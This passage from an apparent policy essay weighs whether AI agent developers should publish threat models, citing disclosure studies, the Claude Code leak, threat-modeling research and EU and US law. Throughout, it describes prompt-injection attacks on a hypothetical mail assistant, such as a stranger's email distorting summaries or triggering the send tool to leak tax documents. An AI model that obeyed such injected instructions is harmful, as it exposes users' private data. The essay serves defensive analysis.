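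The researchers first compared the change in attacks after publication with the change for flaws that stayed secret, and estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, with a standard error of 0.33. In a regression that allowed for lasting differences between the vulnerabilities, the estimated increase was only 0.11. The estimated effect of patching a public flaw went from 0.48 fewer attacks a day to 0.17 more. Only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities attracted any attacks, so a few unusual ones could have strongly influenced the results.

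Arora and colleagues also found that patches can help attackers. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication if the vendor had released a patch, and 40 days if it hadn't. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, then exploit the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the update. New versions of a threat model could have a similar effect. If a developer drops the line "nothing checks the summaries", attackers learn that older copies of the agent lack the check. This matters for an agent that people install themselves, but not for a hosted assistant that the developer updates for everyone at once.

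*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) reports a much larger increase. It used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to find 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and for 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

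That number counts distinct malicious files, so part of the increase came from criminals repackaging the same attack. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains all of it and think other criminals reused attacks that had already worked. The sample also contains only flaws that somebody already had a working exploit for. Attackers who read an ordinary vulnerability report, let alone a threat model, usually have to write their own exploit.

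A disclosed flaw, such as "the approval screen hides the second recipient," gives attackers a specific mistake in specific software. A disclosed design, such as "the user must approve every message," narrows their search, but they still have to find a mistake and work out how to use it. Most of a threat model describes design, so the field studies of disclosed flaws probably overstate how much that part helps attackers.

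These studies may understate what attackers gain from a disclaimer such as "nothing checks the summaries", which discloses something that falls between a design and a flaw. Attackers still need a message that works, but they know the general technique, and no patch can fully stop it. Countermeasures eventually ended the attacks in Mitra and Ransbotham's data, whereas attacks on unchecked summaries might continue until customers changed how they used the assistant.

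The field study *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk* (Wang, Rees and Kannan, 2009) examined public statements about risk rather than disclosures of individual flaws. It compared 62 listed companies that had reported breaches between 1997 and 2008 with 62 that hadn't. A software analysis of the wording of 77 security risk statements from their annual reports found that companies that described actions they were taking were less likely to have a breach later.

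The software classified about 77 percent of cases correctly. Always guessing "breach" would have been right 56 percent of the time, because 43 of the 77 statements came from companies with breaches, so the result is only moderately impressive. The researchers also set aside only a fifth of the data, about 15 statements, for validation and testing.

Publishing the statements may not have affected the result. Companies with better security have more actions to describe, and would probably suffer fewer breaches even if they published nothing. Most such statements are also too vague to guide an attacker. For example, the retailer Kohl's told investors that its systems "may be vulnerable to security breaches". The study does suggest that a buyer can learn something from whether a company describes what it does about a risk or only admits that the risk exists.

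### The leak of Claude Code's source

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's source code. The leak was a rare chance to see what attackers do with a product's internal details. According to *Inside Claude Code*, one version of the program included a file that let people decode its scrambled source. An intern at a blockchain startup published the decoded source, more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had also exposed close to 3,000 internal files days earlier.

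The code revealed far more than a threat model would. VentureBeat warned that attackers could now study how Claude Code runs outside tools and design software projects that trick it into running commands before the user sees a permission prompt. According to Hacklido, the security firm Straiker warned that attackers could write instructions that persist through long sessions.

The first reported attacks were less sophisticated. Within 24 hours, according to Trend Micro, criminals had set up fake copies of the "leaked" code that installed password-stealing malware. They needed only the news of the leak. In a case described by Hacklido, somebody did use the code's contents, publishing five software packages under internal names that appeared in the source. Customers don't need those names, so a developer could leave them out of a public threat model without making it less useful to readers.

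SOCRadar's *Claude Code Leak* (2026), updated on 1 April, found no public evidence that the leak had led to theft of user data or a break-in at Anthropic. None of these accounts describes a real attack that used the exposed permission logic. But they appeared soon after the leak, and a careful attacker would try to hide any link between an attack and the leak.

Hours before the leak, someone had placed malware in axios, a software component that Claude Code users could download from the same registry. TechSpot considered this the more immediate danger to users. Because the two events overlapped, a rise in infected computers that week would be weak evidence of the leak's effect. Claude Code also runs on its users' machines, so skilled attackers could have studied the scrambled program before the leak.

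The leak does show how hard it is to restore secrecy. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic sent takedown notices, but one reached more projects than intended and the company had to retract most of it. Programmers had meanwhile used AI to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other programming languages.

### Whether AI makes secrecy more valuable

Two weeks after the leak, the scheduling company Cal.com announced that it would stop publishing its source code. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, co-founder and CEO Pumfleet (2026) gave security against AI-driven attacks as the only reason. The concern was that AI can read published code and find serious flaws that people have missed for years. According to FOSS Force, Pumfleet then declared in a post that "Open source is dead". Cal.com kept a separate open version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists.

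Critics replied that defenders can use the same tools. One reply in the forum thread *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* argued that a defender who finds a flaw can patch it, permanently denying it to attackers. According to the thread, Discourse, which makes forum software, decided to keep its code open. It's FOSS reported that the code Cal.com ran in production already differed considerably from the public version, including the parts that handled logins and data. Attackers reading the public code were therefore studying a somewhat different product.

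Cal.com's own record doesn't settle the question. GCVE (2026) lists a flaw that let an attacker take over any account by supplying the owner's email address. The flaw became public in January, when a fix was available and the source was still open, and the entry records no exploitation as of the next day. Supporters of open code can point out that somebody found and fixed the flaw, but Pumfleet could reply that an attacker's AI might find the next one first.

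*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between malicious and well-meaning hackers to find flaws. Hackers choose which systems to examine, and a closed system takes more effort to examine than an open one. Malicious hackers sell or exploit the flaws they find, while well-meaning ones report them for a smaller reward, so the extra effort deters more of the well-meaning hackers. If there are enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to find a flaw first in a closed system than in an open one.

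The result depends on the assumption that some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems without effort or expense, for example by coming across flaws by accident. It also measures security by who finds a flaw first, which matters less for prompt injection because a report may not lead to a complete fix. Park and Park know of no rigorous field evidence for or against their conclusion, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened to a closed system if it had been open.

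AI could reduce the cost difference their model depends on. Joe Beach, a reader commenting at FOSS Force in April 2026, expects AI to become so good at reconstructing source code from finished programs that all software will be open in practice. This would apply to agents that people download, but not to a hosted mail assistant, whose code stays on the developer's servers.

Attackers can find flaws in a hosted agent without its code. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), an AI system found vulnerabilities in production agents without access to their private instructions or safety logic. It worked from the task and the public tools, and learned from the agents' responses. If AI makes this kind of search easy, hiding the general design will delay attackers less. Secrecy will still obstruct outside researchers who want to judge the defences, not just break them. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic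 Coding Assistants* (2026) lists the main platforms' closed code among its limitations for this reason.

The opposing argument is that AI lets attackers use details they would once have ignored. A language model could read a thousand threat models in an afternoon, which no criminal would have done by hand, find the products with unguarded summaries, and draft and send a message for each one. The number of attacks might rise even if their success rate didn't, and an estimate of uplift based only on success rates would then miss most of the harm.

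Attackers are exploiting flaws faster. Resilient Cyber cites the Zero Day Clock, a dashboard that tracks 3,515 vulnerabilities with known exploits. In its data, the median time from disclosure to the first observed exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 6 days in 2023 and 4 hours in 2024. Most of the fall came before AI agents were any good at finding flaws, so AI can't be the main cause. The median for recent years may be too low, because the data don't yet include flaws that attackers will take years to exploit. Even so, Arora and colleagues' average of 40 days is a poor guide to how long a developer now has before the first attack.

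The two arguments apply to different kinds of information. Swire distinguishes what attackers can learn by trying from what they can't, and AI makes that distinction sharper. AI makes it easier to discover what can be learned by trying, so hiding that information gains the developer less time. It also lets attackers immediately use information they couldn't have learned that way, if they obtain it. An unfixed gap becomes more dangerous with AI whether or not the developer publishes it.

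Cal.com's decision was about source code. A company can keep its code private and still publish a threat model, as Microsoft does with Windows. Customers who can no longer inspect the code, or pay someone else to, need a document describing what the product protects even more.

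## Studies of how complete threat models are and whether readers can use them

Publishing a threat model protects customers only if the document covers the important threats and somebody acts on it. Researchers have counted the threats that analysts miss, though mostly in systems without AI agents. The evidence on whether readers can use threat models comes largely from interviews.

### What analysts miss

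Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, asked 57 master's students to apply STRIDE to a system for publishing digital newspapers. The students worked in teams, using about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of known threats. Security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied, then checked each team's report against that list. Ten teams analysed a version with no security controls, and in a later year four teams analysed a version with login and access controls.

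| Average result | No security controls (10 teams) | Login and access controls (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours per team | 25 | 74 |
| Correct threats found per hour, not counting time spent writing them up | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Share of applicable threats that the team missed | 64% | 69% |

Most teams did worse than the average. One of the first ten teams found 53 threats and missed only two, but seven found less than a third of the threats that applied. Teams that spent longer didn't find more threats.

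Missing entries in a published threat model are a bigger problem than wrong ones, because readers can see wrong entries and object to them but can't see what was left out. These students mostly didn't realise how many threats they had missed. They rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty, and the teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more. A developer's confidence in its threat model is therefore poor evidence that the model is complete.

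Professionals may do better than students, although these students had more training than many professionals. Scandariato and colleagues cite a Microsoft report that most practitioners had at most two hours of training. The scores also depend on the catalogue, because a threat that wasn't in it couldn't count as missed. A team that analysed the mail assistant with a catalogue that predates language models could get a perfect score without mentioning prompt injection.

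Counting threats also gives a trivial one the same weight as a disastrous one. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared two versions of STRIDE in two industrial case studies. Participants found the same number of threats in a given time with each version, but those using one version, eSTRIDE, found twice as many high-priority threats. Buyers therefore can't assume that the developer with the longest table of threats did the best analysis.

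Medical devices are useful for studying expert practice because regulators require threat models for them. Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, asked 12 security experts from that industry to threat model two invented devices, such as an insulin pump or a surgical robot, with about half an hour for each. The experts moved back and forth between threats and defences instead of working through a list, and some began with a defence and never named the threat it was for. None of them checked the finished model for gaps, so they left out much of Shostack's fourth question, "Did we do a good job?" They might have been more careful with a real product and more time.

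All twelve left some risk for another party to handle. For the insulin pump, several relied on the patient's phone to protect the pump's app from malicious apps. A hospital or patient would need to know about that assumption. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions in 96 threat models of a single system and found that analysts used the assumptions mostly to exclude threats from further analysis. Readers can't see those exclusions unless the developer publishes its assumptions.

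Publication might also make threat models more complete. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment by Shull and colleagues in which people using the same method produced very different threat models. Scandariato and colleagues examined the two categories with the most missed threats and found no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting. If analysts miss different things, a second or third reader should be able to add threats that the first overlooked. This works only if readers who notice a gap tell the developer, which attackers won't do.

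### Threat modeling at New York City Cyber Command

These studies assessed threat model documents and did not measure whether systems became more secure. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues studied threat modeling in daily work at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. In 2017 they taught 25 of its staff Center of Gravity, a method from military planning. An analyst identifies the one asset that everything else depends on, works out what that asset needs and how each of those things could fail, and then plans defences against anyone who could cause the failure.

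After a one-hour class, each person applied the method to their own job, which took 37 minutes on average. Together they proposed 147 defensive measures. They said a third of these were new and nearly another third improved existing defences. Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 were still using the method regularly. Over 120 days, the measures the organisation adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts, stopped the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led to the repair of three flaws in public web servers.

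This is unusually direct evidence that threat modeling can improve security, but the study had no comparison group. Twenty-five security staff might also have found unmonitored systems if they had spent the same two hours discussing their worries without any method.

The quality of the plans matters more for publication. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats staff had identified, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. One of the weaker plans included the lines "Better change control. Better roll back procedures." Unlike a colleague, a customer reading those lines in a public document probably couldn't ask the writer what to change. The leaders judged only what the staff had written down, so their ratings don't show how many threats the staff missed.

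### Threat models from software

Programs that list threats automatically are older than language models. Scandariato and colleagues describe an early Microsoft prototype that generated a very long list, which the analyst then had to prune. Microsoft's next tool did not generate one. A tool that generates a list misses fewer of the threats in its catalogue, but someone still has to decide which ones apply.

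Some developers now ask a language model instead. Kaur, Powers and colleagues interviewed 25 open-source developers for *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical* (2025). One said that ChatGPT was their only resource for identifying threats, and another used it to find defences. The researchers did not assess the quality of anyone's threat models, so the interviews don't show whether ChatGPT's answers were good.

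Scandariato and colleagues put their materials online, so a developer could give a language model the same newspaper system and count correct, wrong and missed threats as the study did. The missed threats would need the most attention, because a language model can write a polished threat model in minutes and readers could easily trust it too much because of that polish. The language model might also score misleadingly well if its training data included the study. The developer could avoid this problem by testing the language model on the developer's own product and checking the results against old vulnerability reports, much as Apache Magpie's maintainers tested their rules.

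### Which threats to agents researchers have tested

A threat model for an agent product may list threats that nobody has demonstrated on a working agent, or defences that nobody has tested. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) compares the threats researchers have described with the attacks they have carried out. It sorts the threats from 66 studies into 32 families, then examines 22 studies that attacked real or simulated agents and released materials such as code or attack prompts.

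Baek and colleagues describe the coverage by area, not as a share of the 32 families. Most of the tests covered prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory and attacks through tools. Few covered human oversight, attacks that persist from one session to the next, or failures in the wider system, such as a compromised supplier. Sixteen of the 22 studies tested agents working alone. Baek and colleagues left out studies without public materials, so other researchers may have filled some of these gaps.

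Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence. The other fifteen can help a developer answer "What can go wrong?" but not whether the product's defences work. The lack of work on human oversight is a particular problem for the mail assistant, which relies on its approval screen. Baek and colleagues list it as an open question when user approval reduces risk and when tired or poorly informed users become another weakness to exploit. The developer can test whether the harness always asks for approval, but has much less evidence that the user will notice a bad message.

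Results from one arrangement of agents may not apply to another. In one study, agents that passed messages along a chain were especially vulnerable to an attacker who altered the messages, but in another, chains were among the arrangements that leaked the least private data. A developer that writes "tested against attacks between agents" should therefore name the attack and the arrangement.

It should also explain what counted as a success. Baek and colleagues distinguish between attacks that change the model's response, attacks that change the agent's plan or choice of action, and attacks that cause a verifiable harmful change. In the mail assistant, an injected message might make the model repeat a stranger's instructions, make it choose the send tool, or get the user's tax documents delivered to the stranger. A test that counted only delivery of the documents would give a much lower attack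 success rate than one that counted every repeated instruction.

### Readers inside the company and outside it

Even colleagues can struggle to use each other's threat models. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organisations. Most said the results were difficult to interpret. Teams read the same document differently, partly because they had no shared conventions for diagrams. One specialist was more worried about people assuming that another team would deal with a threat.

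That mistake is even easier to make when the other team works for a different company. The mail assistant's developer may assume customers will read every message before approving it, while customers assume the developer has filtered out the dangerous ones. A public threat model could correct both assumptions, but only if it lists who is responsible for each defence in words that customers understand.

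Readers with a specific task benefited more from the documents. The Dutch specialists said that a threat model made it easier to do penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Threat modeling also helped some organisations choose software, and in one case an analysis done during procurement later prevented a ransomware attack. These buyers depended on suppliers for information, and the suppliers' security documents varied in detail. This supports Kohnfelder and Shostack's argument that, without a published threat model, customers would have to reconstruct what the supplier already knows.

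Kaur and colleagues found a few developers who had copied an open-source project and inherited its threat model. Their position was similar to that of a firm building the mail assistant into its own product. One assumed that the inherited model was sound, which is the false confidence that Mavaddat fears. Another reviewed it carefully, as advocates of publication hope readers will, then added relevant threats and made sure that later changes to the code didn't invalidate it. Two developers are too few to show which response is more common.

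A company can also rewrite its analysis for people who won't read all of it. At one large open-source project, a security team worked with outside auditors on the threat model and produced a checklist that every developer uses when reviewing code. The team tries to update it when someone reports a vulnerability. The mail assistant's developer could give integrators a similar list of what they must configure themselves. Another developer in the study thought that understanding a program's security implications was the developer's job, and that it was wrong to expect this of users. But the mail assistant's developer can't see which mailbox a customer connects.

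None of these studies gave buyers a threat model and observed what they did with it. A developer could cheaply test the effect on buyers by showing half of a group of potential customers the threat model and the other half its ordinary product pages, then asking each person which mailboxes they would connect and whether they would leave the send tool on. The difference between the two groups' answers would give a first estimate of *d*, the proportion by which publication reduces exposed use, although people don't always do what they say they will.

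Missed threats and inattentive readers both reduce *d*. In the earlier example, readers accounted for 40 percent of exposed use and halved their share, so *d* was 20 percent and customers could tolerate an uplift of 25 percent. Suppose instead that the document warns about only 36 percent of the readers' exposed use, and that readers halve only that part. The 36 percent is the average share of threats that the first ten student teams found. Then *d* falls to 0.40 × 0.36 × 0.5, or about 7 percent, and the tolerable uplift falls to about 8 percent. This is an illustration, since threats aren't equally dangerous and a good developer would describe the worst ones first. Attackers would also learn less from such an incomplete document.

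### Whether the value lies in the making

The Dutch specialists valued threat modeling mainly for the process, not for the quality of the finished document. If they are right, publishing the document might add little. The studies with measurements give this view some support. In New York, staff rated their own ability to mitigate threats an average of 30 percent higher after the training.

The four later student teams wrote login and access requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first, all four assumed that some kind of login existed, although their instructors had asked them to specify it. After using STRIDE, they required hard-to-guess passwords and sessions that expired, and often considered how customers could tell the real newspaper site from a fake. Some of this improvement may have come from spending longer on the same system.

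A company gets these benefits whether or not it publishes anything, so they aren't a reason to publish. But the document is the only part of the work that customers can see. Testers and the more careful of the two open-source developers did find such documents useful. The objection is stronger against a company that publishes a threat model it bought or had a language model write, without doing the analysis.

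### Whether publication leads to writing for show

The Dutch organisations rarely made threat modeling compulsory, because their security staff expected teams to treat it as a box to tick. One specialist predicted that under compliance requirements people "will just not write stuff down anymore". In the open-source interviews, one developer had seen people convince themselves they were secure because they had completed every item in a framework. Both studies recorded what practitioners believed or remembered, and neither compared compulsory threat models with voluntary ones.

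The medical device industry would be a good place to make that comparison, but manufacturers were unwilling to share real threat models with Thompson and colleagues because of intellectual property concerns. The study's invented devices showed how the experts think, but not what their companies send to regulators. The refusal suggests that a legal duty to write threat models doesn't by itself make companies willing to show them to outsiders.

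Researchers can test the claims in a public document and customers can complain about vague ones, which they can't do with an internal form. But developers also have more reason to be vague in public, because rivals and lawyers will read the document too. A weak entry doesn't prove that the developer was writing for show. The New York staff wrote their plans for their own use, and nine of the 25 plans still lacked the detail needed to carry them out.

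Threat models are hard to keep current. Teams in the Dutch organisations seldom revisited theirs, and one specialist said that the system documentation specialists received was "almost never up-to-date". Some open-source developers avoided written models because they go out of date as the code changes. The student teams needed 25 person-hours for a first analysis that missed most of the threats, so a three-person company can't repeat the whole analysis for every weekly release of its mail assistant. It could recheck only the claims that a release affects and put the date of the last check beside each claim, so that readers can see which ones haven't been checked recently.

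## What laws and purchasing rules already require

Some developers will soon have to write something close to a threat model. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, will require a documented risk assessment for every product it covers. American regulators already receive threat models of medical devices, and new AI laws require the largest developers to publish safety documents. These rules differ most in who can read the documents.

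| Rule | Who reads the document | What it contains | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, technical documentation | Authorities that ask for it | Risk assessment, design, test reports | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, user information | Anyone who has the product | Security properties, known risks, instructions | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
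| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review | The regulator | Threat model of a medical device | In use |
| Australia's Secure by Demand guidance | The customer | Threat model of an industrial product | Advice, not law |
| California's SB 53 | The public, with redactions | Plans for catastrophic risks from AI models | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public, with redactions | Much the same | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
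| Code of practice under the EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office in full, the public in summary | Plans and reports on the gravest risks from AI models | In use, for companies that sign |

### The file kept for authorities

Kohnfelder and Shostack call the Cyber Resilience Act "tantamount to requiring" public threat models. They reason that manufacturers must include a risk assessment in a product's technical documentation, and that a threat model is an essential part of any risk assessment.

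Article 13 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to assess the risks of a product's intended and reasonably foreseeable use, considering where it will run and which assets need protection. They must also show which of the Act's security requirements apply and how they meet them. Annex VII also requires a description of the architecture and test reports. A company that did all this well would have answered Shostack's four threat-modelling questions.

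But "technical documentation" here means a file for inspectors, not a manual. The manufacturer keeps it for at least ten years or the support period, whichever is longer, and hands it over if a market surveillance authority (a national regulator that checks products on sale) asks for it and gives a reason. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) confirms that, with one exception, manufacturers don't have to show the file to customers or the public.

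The exception covers commercial open-source software on the Act's list of "important" products, such as browsers, password managers and smart home assistants. Makers of this software may assess their own compliance if they publish the file. A company selling an open-source AI browser might therefore publish its whole risk assessment to avoid an outside examination. For most other agent products, the Act requires a threat model but lets developers keep it private. If the mail assistant's developer decides a security requirement doesn't apply, it must justify the decision in the same file, which customers won't see.

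### What users receive

Kohnfelder and Shostack also cite Annex II, which supports their argument better. It lists the information that must accompany a product, including its security properties, the steps needed for secure use, and any known or foreseeable circumstance, in normal use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. In the European Commission's example, a product's instructions call for a secure network, and the manufacturer must warn users if connecting the product to an insecure one could create significant risks.

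The mail assistant's developer assumes that users read each message before approving it. Some users will foreseeably approve messages without reading them, so the developer would probably have to explain what could happen if they do. It would probably also have to disclose that a stranger's message can distort a summary, even in normal use. If the assistant is meant for integration into other products, the developer must give integrators what they need to meet their obligations under the Act.

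The developer doesn't have to post this information on a public website, but an attacker can get it by installing the product. In effect, the EU has decided that users of mass-market software should have these warnings even though attackers will read them too.

Annex II still requires much less than a threat model. The manufacturer doesn't have to list the threats it has dealt with, explain its defences or give test results. It also initially judges which risks are "significant".

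The Act also requires manufacturers to publish details of vulnerabilities after releasing a fix, though in justified cases they may wait until users have had a chance to install it. This duty doesn't apply to a weakness that no update fixes, so for prompt injection the warning in the user information matters more.

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning to a national response team and ENISA within 24 hours, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The first two deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, but the new reporting platform doesn't yet record that time, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

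### Whether a warning is enough

A developer can't make an unsafe product lawful by describing its dangers. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's final guidance, explains that manufacturers must judge risks by the Act's standard, not by their own tolerance or costs. If the available measures can't deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. The mail assistant's developer might have to remove the send tool instead of warning people about it.

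The Act also forbids selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions. Susceptibility to prompt injection arguably meets this definition. A developer might therefore worry that publishing a statement such as "nothing checks the summaries" would amount to admitting a violation. Omitting the statement would give the developer little protection, because the risk assessment has to cover the same weakness and the authorities can ask for that assessment.

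The Commission says that the ban depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, and that a product needn't be free of all vulnerabilities. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, as of 27 July 2026 the EU had not formally recognised any technical standard that would let manufacturers, including agent developers, presume that their products complied.

### Whether the Act covers a hosted agent

The Act applies to software that users obtain and run themselves. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, another law firm's summary of the final guidance, treats installed apps and browser extensions as covered. A web application that people reach only through a browser is not covered unless it supports the functions of a covered product.

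Many agents combine the two. Suppose the mail assistant is a phone app whose harness runs on the developer's server. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026 draft) treats remote software as part of the product if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer designed it or had it made to order. The harness meets both conditions. A language model that the developer licenses as a standard online service is needed for the app to work but wasn't designed by or made to order for the developer, so it counts as something like a bought-in component. The developer must assess the risks it brings and check the supplier carefully.

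The law would therefore require warnings for an assistant offered as an app but not for the same assistant offered as a web page. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms had the least public safety information, and the Act won't change this for platforms that customers use entirely through a browser.

Products first sold before 11 December 2027 are also exempt from most of the Act until the manufacturer substantially modifies them. In the draft, the European Commission counts every copy of a downloadable program as placed on the market when the manufacturer first offers that version. Later versions keep the original date if the changes are minor. According to Addleshaw Goddard, an update may be substantial if it alters data flows or adds externally reachable interfaces in ways the original risk assessment didn't cover. For example, connecting an old mail assistant to the user's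 bank might end its exemption, though correcting a spelling mistake on its approval screen wouldn't.

### Medical devices and industrial systems

Most manufacturers will assess their own compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, and an authority may never ask for the file. The FDA, by contrast, receives a medical device's threat model when it reviews the device before sale, so patients and hospitals have more reason to expect that someone outside the company has read it, though they can't read it themselves.

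Kohnfelder and Shostack describe what hospitals miss when comparing devices. For example, one infusion pump might send its logs only to the manufacturer's cloud, while another lets the hospital choose where to keep them. A buyer could see this difference at a glance in the kind of system diagram that the FDA recommends for submissions, but a threat model shared only under a confidentiality agreement comes too late for the comparison. The health sector's model contract includes a secure design clause that may require the manufacturer to have a threat model, but not to show it.

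Australia's Secure by Demand guidance calls for buyers of operational technology (the systems that run factories, power stations and similar sites) to make a "full and detailed threat model" a condition of purchase. Suppliers have no legal duty to comply, so the guidance works only for buyers whose business they need. A bank choosing an agent for 50,000 employees could put the same requirement in its tender and probably get an answer, but a dentist with four employees could not.

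Large customers already question suppliers about security, usually through long questionnaires or contract terms. Kohnfelder and Shostack say from experience that these are expensive and satisfy neither side, and suggest that a public threat model could replace some of this work. A supplier would then answer the common questions once, and small customers could read the answers large ones had obtained.

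### What the AI laws make developers publish

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained an AI model with a very large amount of computing power. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new model trained with that much computing power. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risks covered include models helping with biological weapons and models escaping their developers' control.

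Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than removing information without notice, because readers can tell a withheld detail from an oversight. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks and will also permit redactions.

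The EU's code of practice helps developers of the most capable models comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents when needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and may leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

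None of these documents is a threat model of an agent product. They mainly cover harm a model could do to society, but the mail assistant's customers need to know how a stranger's email could harm them. A leaked tax return falls far below California's threshold. The company selling the assistant may not have trained its own model, in which case these duties fall on its supplier. Customers can't learn from the supplier's report whether the harness blocks the send tool until the user approves the text.

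### Guidance written for agents

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop advanced AI models, says everyone from the model's developer to the user shares responsibility for agent security. In its June 2026 brief, it recommends tailoring security guidance to the parts each group controls and helping users understand the risks of particular uses. It warns that people who click through approval requests may provide only "the illusion of oversight". A developer could hardly follow this advice without disclosing some of its assumptions. But the Forum lists "meaningful transparency" only as one of the tradeoffs in agent security, and doesn't advise its members to publish threat models.

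In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked the public for information about agent security, including threats, defences and ways of assessing them, but its request made no recommendations. One reply came from the OpenID Foundation, a group that works on digital identity. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) proposes that companies providing tools for agents publish signed, machine-readable descriptions of each tool's address, abilities and cryptographic keys, so that an agent can check what it is connecting to. Such a description could confirm that the mail assistant had reached the real calendar service, but it wouldn't show what would happen if a calendar entry contained an injected instruction.

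The OpenID Foundation also suggests facts that a threat model could include. Its members have seen organisations store login tokens that stay valid for four months, and it recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes. Many users also give agents their passwords, so every log shows the agent's actions as the user's. A developer could state how long its tokens last and whether the agent has its own identity. This would tell customers how long a stolen token stays useful, which an attacker who stole one would soon find out anyway.

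### Liability for a claim that proves false

A company can get into legal trouble for publishing an untrue security claim. Kohnfelder and Shostack imagine a one-sentence threat model that says the company has fully mitigated every threat it found. They warn that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might take this as a promise that the product has no security problems, and treat it as deceptive.

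The FTC has pursued more specific claims, accusing the video-calling company Zoom in 2020 of advertising end-to-end encryption that it didn't provide. Zoom settled. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds over its security disclosures. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of that case but allowed fraud claims about a security statement on the company's website to proceed. The agency dropped the case in November 2025. In both disputes the government alleged that the company's public statements contradicted its practices, which is the mismatch that worries Mavaddat.

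The law thus gives developers a reason to be vague, because a single counterexample can disprove "no message leaves without approval", while "we take prompt injection seriously" is hard to prove false. A developer can reduce the legal risk of a specific claim by naming the version and settings to which it applies, testing it before each release and correcting it promptly. Lawmakers could also follow SB 53, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A similar exemption for product threat models would protect an honest developer whose product had a bug, but not one that knew its approval screen didn't work.

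Disclaimers have limits too, because no contract term can exclude a developer's liability under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product even when it runs on the developer's servers. A clear warning may still help the developer, because courts will consider a product's instructions when deciding whether it was defective. The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. An assistant that deleted a family's mail could therefore lead to a claim, but one that leaked the mail probably could not, unless the leak caused another harm the directive covers.

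### Mandatory or voluntary publication

When publication is voluntary, the developers who publish tend to be those who are proud of their work, and customers learn nothing about the rest. A legal duty would also cover developers who would otherwise publish nothing. But one of the Dutch security specialists expected people to stop writing things down under compliance rules, and a company facing fines would have its lawyers edit every line. The cost would also be hardest on small firms, many of which already struggle to apply the Cyber Resilience Act.

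Even Kohnfelder and Shostack don't ask for a mandate. They say that some products can do without a public threat model and that not having one doesn't prove a product is weak. They also oppose settling on a standard format before more companies have published and readers have seen which forms work. A law would need to specify minimum contents, because otherwise a company could comply by publishing a page of generalities.

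A narrower duty, like the one in the Cyber Resilience Act, seems more promising than requiring developers to publish the whole threat model. Under the Act, the developer gives users a short account of the main risks and keeps the full analysis for the authorities, who can compare the two. If the mail assistant's private file described the unguarded summaries as a serious risk and the user information didn't mention them, an inspector could ask why. Lawmakers could extend this duty to hosted agents and add the developer's main assumptions to the required information.

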